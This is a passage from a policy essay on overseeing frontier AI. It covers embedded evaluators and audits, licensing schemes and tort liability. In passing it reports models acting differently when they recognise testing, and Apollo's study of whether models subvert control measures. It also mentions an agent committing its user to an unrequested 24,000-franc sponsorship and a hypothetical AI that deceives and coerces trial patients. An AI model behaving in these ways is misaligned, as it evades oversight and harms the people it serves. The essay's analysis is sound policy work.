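Models may also behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives this as one of three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough (*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026). The second reason is that some of the worst failures could happen while a company is still using a model internally. Apollo argues that the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which began during an OpenAI evaluation, arose too early in development for a test of the final version to catch it. The third reason is that safety often depends on the company as much as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs and how staff respond to an alarm.

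### What an auditor has to see

An outside auditor can examine the company as well as the model. The most detailed plan for this is *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, with Dreksler and a large group of other co-authors. They want auditors to verify what developers claim about safety and security, and to judge developers' practices against relevant standards. They argue that publishing more information cannot replace audits, because some important details are legitimately secret and others take an expert to interpret.

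Auditors would need access to a model's internal workings, records of its training and of the company's safety decisions, information about how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. Outside evaluators often have much less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that limited access, information and time can make their tests less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, but does not define the term. A company could therefore satisfy a badly written audit requirement by giving an auditor a week with the public version of its chatbot.

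Because auditors will not always see the same things, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors still depend heavily on information from the company, and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI.
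- **AAL-2** requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and an assessment of risks across the whole company. It is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. At the highest level, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered.

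With today's methods, an audit depends partly on trust in the company being audited. Audits are still useful, because a company that lies to an auditor takes a greater risk than one that leaves something out of a press release. A licensing authority or an insurer that relies on an audit should know which level it reached and when it was done. Developers change their models and the software around them so often that Brundage and colleagues think a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and they want a fresh review after a new release or a serious incident.

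Their plan covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. It goes beyond the dangers that most concern safety researchers, but it has no separate category for discrimination.

METR has already carried out partial versions. When it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees, according to its review. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text these models produce before they answer. Four competitors agreed to this, which suggests that trade secrets need not prevent serious outside scrutiny, at least when companies choose to take part.

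A shortage of time and staff can undermine an audit even when the auditors have good access. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days at OpenAI in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

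### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most arrangements so far, the company being audited chooses its auditor, so an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. To reduce this pressure, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want a waiting period for people who move between jobs at an auditor and a developer, and they call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

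They also want a body that audits the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants of American listed companies. Arnold and Toner had suggested a similar body in 2024. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a smaller step, a state registry of AI auditors. Customers could use a registry to find auditors, but they could not judge the quality of an auditor's tests from the registry by itself.

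Several of the plan's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if audits became compulsory. The plan may still be right, and these organisations have more practical experience than almost anyone else. But the plan comes from the same professional network as the two large surveys, and Dreksler co-wrote all three.

Funding creates the same problem for research on evaluation. One of the two funders Hong and colleagues name is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies that had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The team says the funders had no authority over the design. It also registered its main outcome in advance and fixed its analysis plan before learning who had used AI, which would have made it hard to adjust the main result to suit the funders.

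The new arrangements within companies show how hard independence is to define. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued against such ties in an open letter. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding are still unsettled and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

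An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the company it evaluates. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the nonprofit research laboratory takes no money from OpenAI for its assessment there. But OpenAI provides the computing power and equipment, approves each team member and decides on requests for further access.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

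In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. At the end of the month, both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a commitment to independent auditors or evaluators.

The negotiations that followed were mostly about control. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI soon published principles for outside assessors, including that a company should have time to fix problems before the findings come out. This is standard for software vulnerabilities, where early publication helps attackers, but it could also delay bad news until after a product launch. In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators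 could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open, according to the Reuters story, which NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic has encouraged employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator. Anthropic's other partners have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs approval to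 publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Apollo's team will investigate whether models try to subvert the measures meant to keep them under control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the team's questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. These questions are about what models tend to do, and testing a finished model from outside could answer only the second.

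The terms differ considerably. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two of those at OpenAI. The details come from NDTV, Transluce's announcement and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes Apollo's terms at length.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
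| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests and records |
| **Publication** | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI may request redactions; Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing about internal-only models |

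METR's work at OpenAI is also narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR may set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed.

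Critics concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to speak to employees. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before it fired him and two other safety employees, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee, which largely confirms the criticism for its own pilot.

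Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots as valuable work that OpenAI commissioned voluntarily, but agrees that they fall short of the pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does little to help the public check OpenAI's claims about them.

Both Apollo Research and Transluce are allowed to explain publicly the limits on their work, which gives the pilots one protection against a misleading clean result. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Readers can then distinguish "we found no deception" from "we found no deception in the records that OpenAI showed us". Transluce's pilot does not start until December, and Apollo's will continue into 2027, so by late November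 2026 the promises had produced teams and contracts at OpenAI, but not yet evidence about whether its models are safe.

### When a result has to change a decision

Even a full set of reports may not affect what companies build. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Publishing the findings gives them some influence, because customers may leave, employees may protest, and a company that ignored a published warning may find it harder to call a later accident unforeseeable. But these pressures are weakest when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

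A rule can attach a more definite consequence to a test result. A company can commit in advance to hold back any model that crosses a threshold, though it can also rewrite the commitment. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits before they buy AI systems, and that insurers and investors could help create demand for audits. A regulator could go further and make a model's release depend on its test results. All of these rules need agreed thresholds, which the biology trial lacked, and a way to handle a model that passed only because the test was too short or too easy.

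The voluntary system in the United States has no such rule. Anthropic has agreed to let METR tell the public if METR concludes that a Claude model is dangerous, but Anthropic still decides whether to release the model.

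## Would a licence requirement keep dangerous models from being built or released?

A licence requirement would let officials forbid a company to release a model and, under some proposals, to train it. This would probably stop some dangerous models. But officials would depend on the same imperfect tests that companies use now, and their refusal would not bind developers in other countries.

### Four kinds of rule

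People use the word "licensing" for several different rules. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes registration from licensing by how much the government does before an activity starts. Registration is close to a formality in which the developer supplies information so that officials can monitor the activity and respond if something goes wrong. With licensing, officials first review an application and may refuse it. The application can be for a company, a finished model or a planned training run.

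| Rule | What the developer must do | What officials can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell the government about a model or a planned training run | Nothing, unless another law gives them the power |
| Developer licence | Show that the company is fit to build or sell AI | The company's whole AI business |
| Release approval | Show that a particular model is safe enough to release | The release, but not the training |
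| Training permission | Show, before training starts, that its security and safety plans are adequate | The training run |

A scheme's name can be misleading. American pesticide makers "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency approves a product only after weighing its costs and benefits.

Which dangerous models a licensing law covers also depends on how it decides who needs a licence. In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a licence for dominant technology platforms, including those that offer generative AI. Their bill defined dominance by user numbers and sales, so a small company with a very dangerous model would not have needed a licence.

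### The case for licensing the most dangerous models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a detailed case for licensing frontier models. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them necessarily endorsed every claim. The paper starts from three problems: a model may have dangerous abilities that nobody expected or noticed, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once many people have access, and the abilities spread quickly to others. For example, Meta shared its LLaMA model only with approved researchers in February 2023, but within a week users had posted copies on several websites, and fining a company for such a leak would not retrieve them.

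Anderljung and colleagues considered licences justified only for the highest-risk AI activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other regulation looks inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and wanted governments to begin with safety standards and better information about what companies were building. A supervisory authority with powers to inspect and fine could enforce those standards without licensing, but it would mostly act after a company had broken them.

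Anderljung and colleagues doubt that, if licences became necessary, requiring them only for release would be enough. A thief could steal a model before its release. Companies also use models internally and test them on a small scale before releasing them. They may never release some models, and only use them to develop other products. The Hugging Face breach shows how a model can harm outsiders before anyone would have applied for a release licence.

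They therefore suggest a second licence, for development. To get it, a company might have to protect its models against theft, assess the risks before a training run and keep a register of incidents. Other laws already require permission at this stage when the object itself is dangerous. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, pass a security assessment and accept inspections.

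A release licence could set different conditions depending on a model's risks. Under the scheme that Anderljung and colleagues sketch, a model with no severe risks would face no extra restrictions, while one whose risks are uncertain might need close monitoring for a year. A model that helps scientists design vaccines, but could also help someone design a virus that evades them, might be available only with strong safeguards or for approved uses. If nothing could reduce a severe risk enough, the developer would have to store the model securely, not release it, and consider deleting it.

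### What makes approval work for drugs and aircraft

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after checking its taste, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The solvent was a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that the following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug.

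Under a licensing system, a company has to show that its product is safe. This matters a great deal for AI because the evidence is often inconclusive. An inconclusive test then leads to more testing, whereas the model would be released if the government had to prove danger before it could act.

Procedural details can shift the burden back to the regulator, however. The 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, Congress extended this to 180 days and required trials of whether drugs worked. An AI law would need to specify what happens if the regulator runs out of time.

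Requiring approval also gives companies a reason to investigate their own products. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies find out. AI companies have less reason to comply with regulators, since rich ones can treat fines as an ordinary cost of business. Sarah Myers West co-wrote the passage. It is compatible with her 2023 warning that licensing might become a checkbox exercise, because a drug company cannot pass the FDA's review by ticking boxes.

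Drug companies first study dosage and toxicity in the laboratory, then run several phases of trials, which can involve thousands of patients. FDA experts take 6 to 10 months to review the results. For a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design a set of tests to show whether the plane meets federal safety rules. The manufacturer then tests prototypes on the ground and in flight.

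*Certified Safe*, which its author wrote as a research project for a University of Chicago fellowship, adapts the FAA's procedure to AI:

1. A developer that plans to use more than a set amount of computing power applies for permission to train. It describes the model, its expected abilities and its safety and security measures.
2. While the regulator monitors the training, it sets the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
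3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator specifies how the developer may release it and what safety measures must continue.

Licensing would be practical in some respects. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so the regulator would not have to read thousands of applications. Officials could also intervene at different stages of AI development, much as they can at the design, prototype and sale of an aircraft. But the author acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable tests for them, and that a company might secretly use an unapproved model internally.

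The comparison is weakest where drug and aircraft regulators rely on knowledge that AI regulators lack. A drug company says which disease its product treats, and a trial can measure what happens to patients. Car safety officials can model crash tests on common accidents. But Guha and colleagues call frontier models "taskless" because their developers do not build them for one purpose and may not know how people will use them. No one can run a trial to see whether a model causes a pandemic, so regulators would have to rely on the stand-ins described earlier.

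AI models also change more often than drugs. A licence would mean little if a developer could alter the model substantially the next day, but a full review of every update would delay useful fixes. The FDA already faces this problem with medical devices that contain AI, of which it had approved 950 by August 2024. It has begun to explore approving some future updates in advance, though not changes such as use on a different group of patients. It is easier to judge whether an update matters for those devices, which have a defined medical purpose, than for a general-purpose model, where a small change could affect thousands of uses.

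Recalls may also be less effective for AI models than for planes. The FAA can ground every plane of a faulty type, as it did with Boeing's 737-9 MAX in 2024. A company that runs a model on its own servers can likewise switch it off, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

### An invented example of error

As an invented example, suppose developers submit 100 models for release approval, of which 5 are dangerous. The regulator's test catches 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. It therefore blocks 4 dangerous models and passes 1. It also blocks 9 or 10 of the 95 safe models, so about 70% of the models it blocks are safe.

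Whether the licence is worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do. If releasing one dangerous model causes expected harm *H* and blocking one safe model costs *C*, the licence prevents 4*H* of harm at a cost of 9.5*C*, so it is worthwhile if *H* is more than about 2.4 times *C*. A model that writes slightly better scam emails may not do that much harm. But if blocking a safe model costs $1 billion and releasing a dangerous one causes $100 billion of harm, the licence prevents $400 billion of harm at a cost of $9.5 billion.

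The dangerous model that passes would cause another $100 billion of harm, so a licence requirement can be well worth having and still fail to prevent a catastrophe.

Suppose the regulator used a stricter test that catches 95% of dangerous models but wrongly fails 40% of safe ones. On average, it would stop 0.75 more dangerous models than the first test and block 28.5 more safe ones, so switching is worthwhile only if *H* is more than 38 times *C*. Someone who thinks a dangerous model would do ten times as much harm as blocking a safe one would accept the first test and reject the stricter one.

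The result also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only one in a thousand is dangerous, then out of every 100 models the original test stops an average of 0.08 dangerous ones and blocks about 10 safe ones. *H* would then have to be about 125 times *C*. Two researchers could agree about the quality of the test and the harm a dangerous model would cause but still disagree about the licence because one thinks such models are very rare, and testing an individual model would not settle that disagreement.

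Rules on repeat applications also matter. If a developer could resubmit a rejected dangerous model without fixing it, and each attempt had an independent 20% chance of passing, the model would have a 49% chance of passing within three attempts. The real chance would be lower because repeated tests would often give the same result, but a regulator should still ask what the developer has changed.

The developer of a safe model that fails review can also resubmit it, so the result is usually a delay and not a permanent ban. The delay may still be expensive. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy and cost more than delaying a medical treatment. This objection is strongest when a new model can do valuable things that no approved model can. Otherwise people could use approved models in the meantime.

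### Objections and replies

**Regulators may not know enough to run a licensing scheme.** Guha and colleagues note that an agency would have to define its criteria, judge applications, monitor companies and revoke licences. Agencies that already oversee fields such as medicine may understand the dangers there better than a new AI regulator would. Stanford HAI's summary of the work, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that building an agency and agreeing on standards would take months or years.

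Regulators' lack of knowledge is a good reason to delay a licence requirement, but also a reason to start building the agency that would issue licences. Anderljung and colleagues recommend investing early in expertise and test methods. An approval system could also make developers pay for much of the research, as drug companies do. Officials would still need to understand the results well enough to reject bad evidence.

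Guha and colleagues also question whether a licence would target the right thing. They found that the advice chatbots gave students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 on making a pandemic virus was substantially similar to what Wikipedia offered. If AI adds little, controls on laboratories and on suppliers of biological materials might work better. This was a fair objection to licensing those chatbots, but it does not settle what more capable models can add. Anderljung and colleagues agree that officials should count only the extra danger a model creates, and they want companies that make DNA to screen their orders whether or not AI needs a licence.

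**Large companies may benefit.** A regulator that depends on developers for its knowledge of AI would be vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Even an honest regulator could strengthen large companies, because they can afford legal fees and delays that would ruin a start-up or a university laboratory.

A licence that applied only to the most expensive models would spare most small developers. The most capable models already cost more than $100 million to train in 2024, according to *Certified Safe*. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest financial help for smaller applicants and a waiting period before regulators can work for the companies they supervised. These measures would reduce the problem, but a licence could still protect the leading companies from serious new competitors.

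Companies can also influence the rules before a regulator exists. In May 2026 the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to the signing of an order on testing frontier models, then cancelled the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) attribute the cancellation to last-minute calls, even though the order was voluntary and very deferential to the industry. The draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model before release, and the version Trump signed in June gave it 30, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Trump said he worried that the order would weaken American companies in their competition with China. Companies would have much more reason to lobby against a law that could stop their products.

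The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fears that officials would use the power to approve models to punish companies they dislike. To prevent this, the law would need to set narrow grounds for refusal, require written reasons and allow a quick appeal to a court. Those protections would reduce safety, because a regulator that has to defend every refusal in court may approve a model when the evidence is unclear.

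**Some models would be released without a licence.** An American licence requirement can keep a foreign company from selling an unlicensed model to American businesses, but it can't stop a criminal from downloading one that has been released openly. If the requirement blocks a model and a foreign developer openly releases a similar one six months later, it has delayed access by six months. Rivals have sometimes caught up about that fast. Google DeepMind had developed a model that outperformed GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, although Anderljung and colleagues caution that their examples may not be typical.

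A six-month delay could be valuable, but only if governments used the time, for example to repair software or prepare medical defences. A licence that required better security would also make it harder for foreign governments to steal American models. But a licence cannot keep a dangerous ability out of the world for long unless other countries adopt similar rules or the ability remains too expensive for most developers.

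**The US Constitution may limit licensing.** American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require people to get the government's permission before speaking or publishing. The Cato Institute notes that people can use AI to create expressive content, which makes the risk of political retaliation more serious. A company might argue that a release licence restricts its own speech or its users' speech. The government would probably answer that it was regulating a dangerous capability, whatever opinions users expressed. That answer would be more convincing for a rule about help with making viruses than for one about misinformation. A requirement to secure a data centre before training would be even easier to defend, because it does not depend on what the model writes.

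### Who wants licences, and which ones

Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to license companies that released sophisticated general-purpose models or used AI in high-risk situations. Applicants would have to test their models, manage risks, control the quality of their data, report incidents and accept audits. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also spoke in the Senate in favour of licensing. Microsoft proposed licences for both large models and the data centres that host them.

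The public seemed receptive too. Anderljung and colleagues cite American polls from 2022 and 2023 in which 52% and 70% supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance. Such polls do not show how many people would accept a long delay or higher prices.

The idea briefly came up again at the White House in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, said officials were considering an order under which companies would release risky models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported. Less than a month later, Trump signed the voluntary order instead. At the state level, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives anyone the power to block a release in advance, as *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* points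 out.

On 1 October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, proposed a much broader system. Every AI company would need a federal charter, modelled on those of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, while a new authority would approve smaller ones. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. High-risk systems would need to pass tests in government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order a company to shut a system down.

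Many of the conditions have little to do with testing models. No company could own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. Boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate as well as a safety specialist, and companies would need permission to use copyrighted work. Jayapal's office argues in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) that separate bills on privacy, workers' rights and competition have allowed lobbyists to divide the people who would benefit from them. Former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan and the Tech Oversight Project have praised the plan, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*.

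As of late November the proposal was still a framework rather than a bill, and it did not define "AI company". Congress would therefore have to decide whether a hospital that adapts a model for its own patients needs a charter. Requiring Congress to approve the largest companies could also make politics more important than safety in the cases where the risk is greatest.

Support for licensing has not been shown to be as broad as support for safety evaluations. Neither large survey asked about it, and Bengio and colleagues backed it only conditionally. The AI Now Institute, an important test of wider agreement because it works on AI ethics, draws lessons from the FDA but does not treat it as a road map.

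Supporters of licensing disagree about which companies should need a licence and what they should have to prove. Anderljung and colleagues would require licences only for a few models that might cause large-scale harm, while Jayapal would use them to reorganise the whole industry. A safety researcher might support her tests and shutdown powers but oppose requiring every small AI company to obtain a charter. A critic of corporate power might find the narrower licence useless because it would leave the largest companies intact and give them the government's approval.

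## Could the threat of lawsuits make AI developers more careful?

A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to make them safer, even if no official examines them. The threat of lawsuits gives developers an incentive to prevent injuries to individuals, and courts are already hearing such cases. The incentive to prevent catastrophes is much weaker, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and the worst outcomes would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit.

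### What a claimant has to prove

Most claims for accidental harm rely on negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Product liability depends on whether the product was defective. A few activities, such as blasting with explosives, carry strict liability, which means the people who do them must pay for the resulting harm however careful they were.

| | Negligence | Product liability | Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity |
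|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty** | The developer had to take reasonable care to protect people such as the claimant | The developer supplied a product | The activity is uncommon and very risky even when everyone takes care |
| **Breach or defect** | The developer did not take reasonable care | The product had an unsafe design, a manufacturing fault or inadequate warnings | Nothing to prove |
| **Causation** | The carelessness caused the harm | The defect caused the harm | The dangerous nature of the activity caused the harm |
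| **Damage** | Death, injury or another loss that the law compensates | The same | The same |

The categories overlap because American courts can hold a seller strictly liable for a defect, so lawyers often plead both strict liability and negligence. In *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, accuse OpenAI of unsafe design and inadequate warnings, and they plead each accusation as both strict product liability and negligence.

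OpenAI, for example, has contested these elements in recent suits. Survivors and victims' families are suing it over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which they say ChatGPT encouraged or enabled. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Curley's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (2026). In October 2026 it also argued that ChatGPT does not count as a product, according to Emily Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). In the Raine case, it disputes causation and blames the boy's "misuse" of the chatbot, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

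Breach may be the hardest element to prove. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains that a claimant must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Under current American law, not building the system doesn't count as one. This requirement is a serious obstacle when even the developer doesn't know how to make a model behave reliably.

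The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, are suing OpenAI over her death in February 2026, after ChatGPT allegedly coached her off her medication. They point to OpenAI's published rules for its models, which don't let users override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text but give less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. They argue that OpenAI could have made the medical limit equally firm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Their allegations are unproven.

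AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, make it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Negligence law generally covers only foreseeable harm, and neither the man nor the developer foresaw this step. A court could decide that failures of this general kind are foreseeable, but it would still have to divide the blame between user and developer. Yao wants developers to keep tamper-evident logs, and wants courts to hold any missing logs against the developer. California's AB 316 already stops defendants from escaping liability just by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

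A biological attack would raise a different causation problem. Civil claimants usually have to show that their account is more likely than not. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the best estimate was that AI made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. If that ratio applied to attackers, about 100 of every 142 who succeeded with AI would have succeeded without it. The chance that AI made the difference in a given attack would be about 30%, too low to meet the usual standard. A claimant would need evidence about the particular attacker, such as a chat log in which the model corrected a fatal mistake.

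### Why the choice of rule matters

In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the economist Steven Shavell uses a simple model to compare liability rules. If a company spends *x* on care, an accident that does harm *h* has probability *p*(*x*). Society does best when the company minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing a $1 billion accident. Spending $10 million on safety would cut the chance to 2%, and spending $30 million would cut it to 1%. The expected total cost is $50 million without safety spending, $30 million with the smaller budget and $40 million with the larger one, so the smaller budget is best.

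Under strict liability, the developer bears the whole total and chooses the $10 million budget. Under negligence, it makes the same choice if the court sets the standard of care correctly, because a developer that meets the standard owes nothing for an accident.

The rules lead to different decisions about whether to release the model at all. If the model would earn $15 million before safety and liability costs, a developer liable only for negligence would spend $10 million on safety, release it, and make a $5 million profit. But the model would still cause $20 million of expected harm, so society would be better off without it. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for that harm too, so it would not release the model.

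Strict liability also requires less expertise from the court, which has to measure the harm but not work out how much care would have been best. Under negligence, precautions that a court can't observe, such as how seriously staff take a worrying test result, will not affect the verdict. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns that judges without technical knowledge could shape AI development in unintended ways. Strict liability would reduce this problem but not remove it, because someone would still have to decide which models are abnormally dangerous.

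### Lawsuits or regulation?

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four grounds for choosing between the two:

- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk;
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do;
- whether it would actually face a lawsuit;
- how much each system costs to run.

For most everyday harms from AI, these considerations favour lawsuits. Developers know more about their models than officials do, and a large company can afford to compensate a family. Weil expects that victims will often be able to trace the harm to a specific system and its developer. Courts also spend time only on models that have hurt someone.

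After a catastrophe, however, the company could not pay for the damage, and there might be no working court in which to sue it. The company's superior knowledge of the risks is less useful if it doesn't expect to pay for the harm. Regulation is also relatively cheap to run when only a handful of companies build frontier models. Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk perfectly, and that society generally does best to use both.

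Legal scholars disagree about whether tort law or regulation should lead. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) argues for giving it the leading role in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. To defend that position, he needs a way to make developers pay for harms that no court could compensate.

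### Damages for a catastrophe that has not happened

The judgment-proof problem can be very large. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and its model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but since the company can lose only $100 billion, its expected payment is $10 million. It would therefore have a financial reason to spend only up to $10 million on removing a risk with an expected harm of $1 billion. Once the damage is enough to bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets, as Weil points out in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*.

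*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, when a smaller accident has the same cause. Courts would award punitive damages, which are payments beyond what is needed to compensate the victim, when an accident reveals a fault that could also have led to an uninsurable disaster. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them. Some fall ill and sue. The developer had released a system that would deceive people to reach a goal, and was lucky to discover this without a catastrophe.

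Suppose, using invented figures, that a fault in a released model creates a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $100 million. The same fault has a 1% chance of causing an accident that a court can compensate. For the developer's expected payment at release to equal the expected loss from the catastrophe, the court must award $10 billion on top of compensation for the accident, because 1% of $10 billion is $100 million.

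This gives the right incentive only if precautions reduce both risks by the same proportion. If a precaution halves the chance of both the small accident and the catastrophe, the developer saves $50 million in expected damages, and the expected loss from the catastrophe also falls by $50 million.

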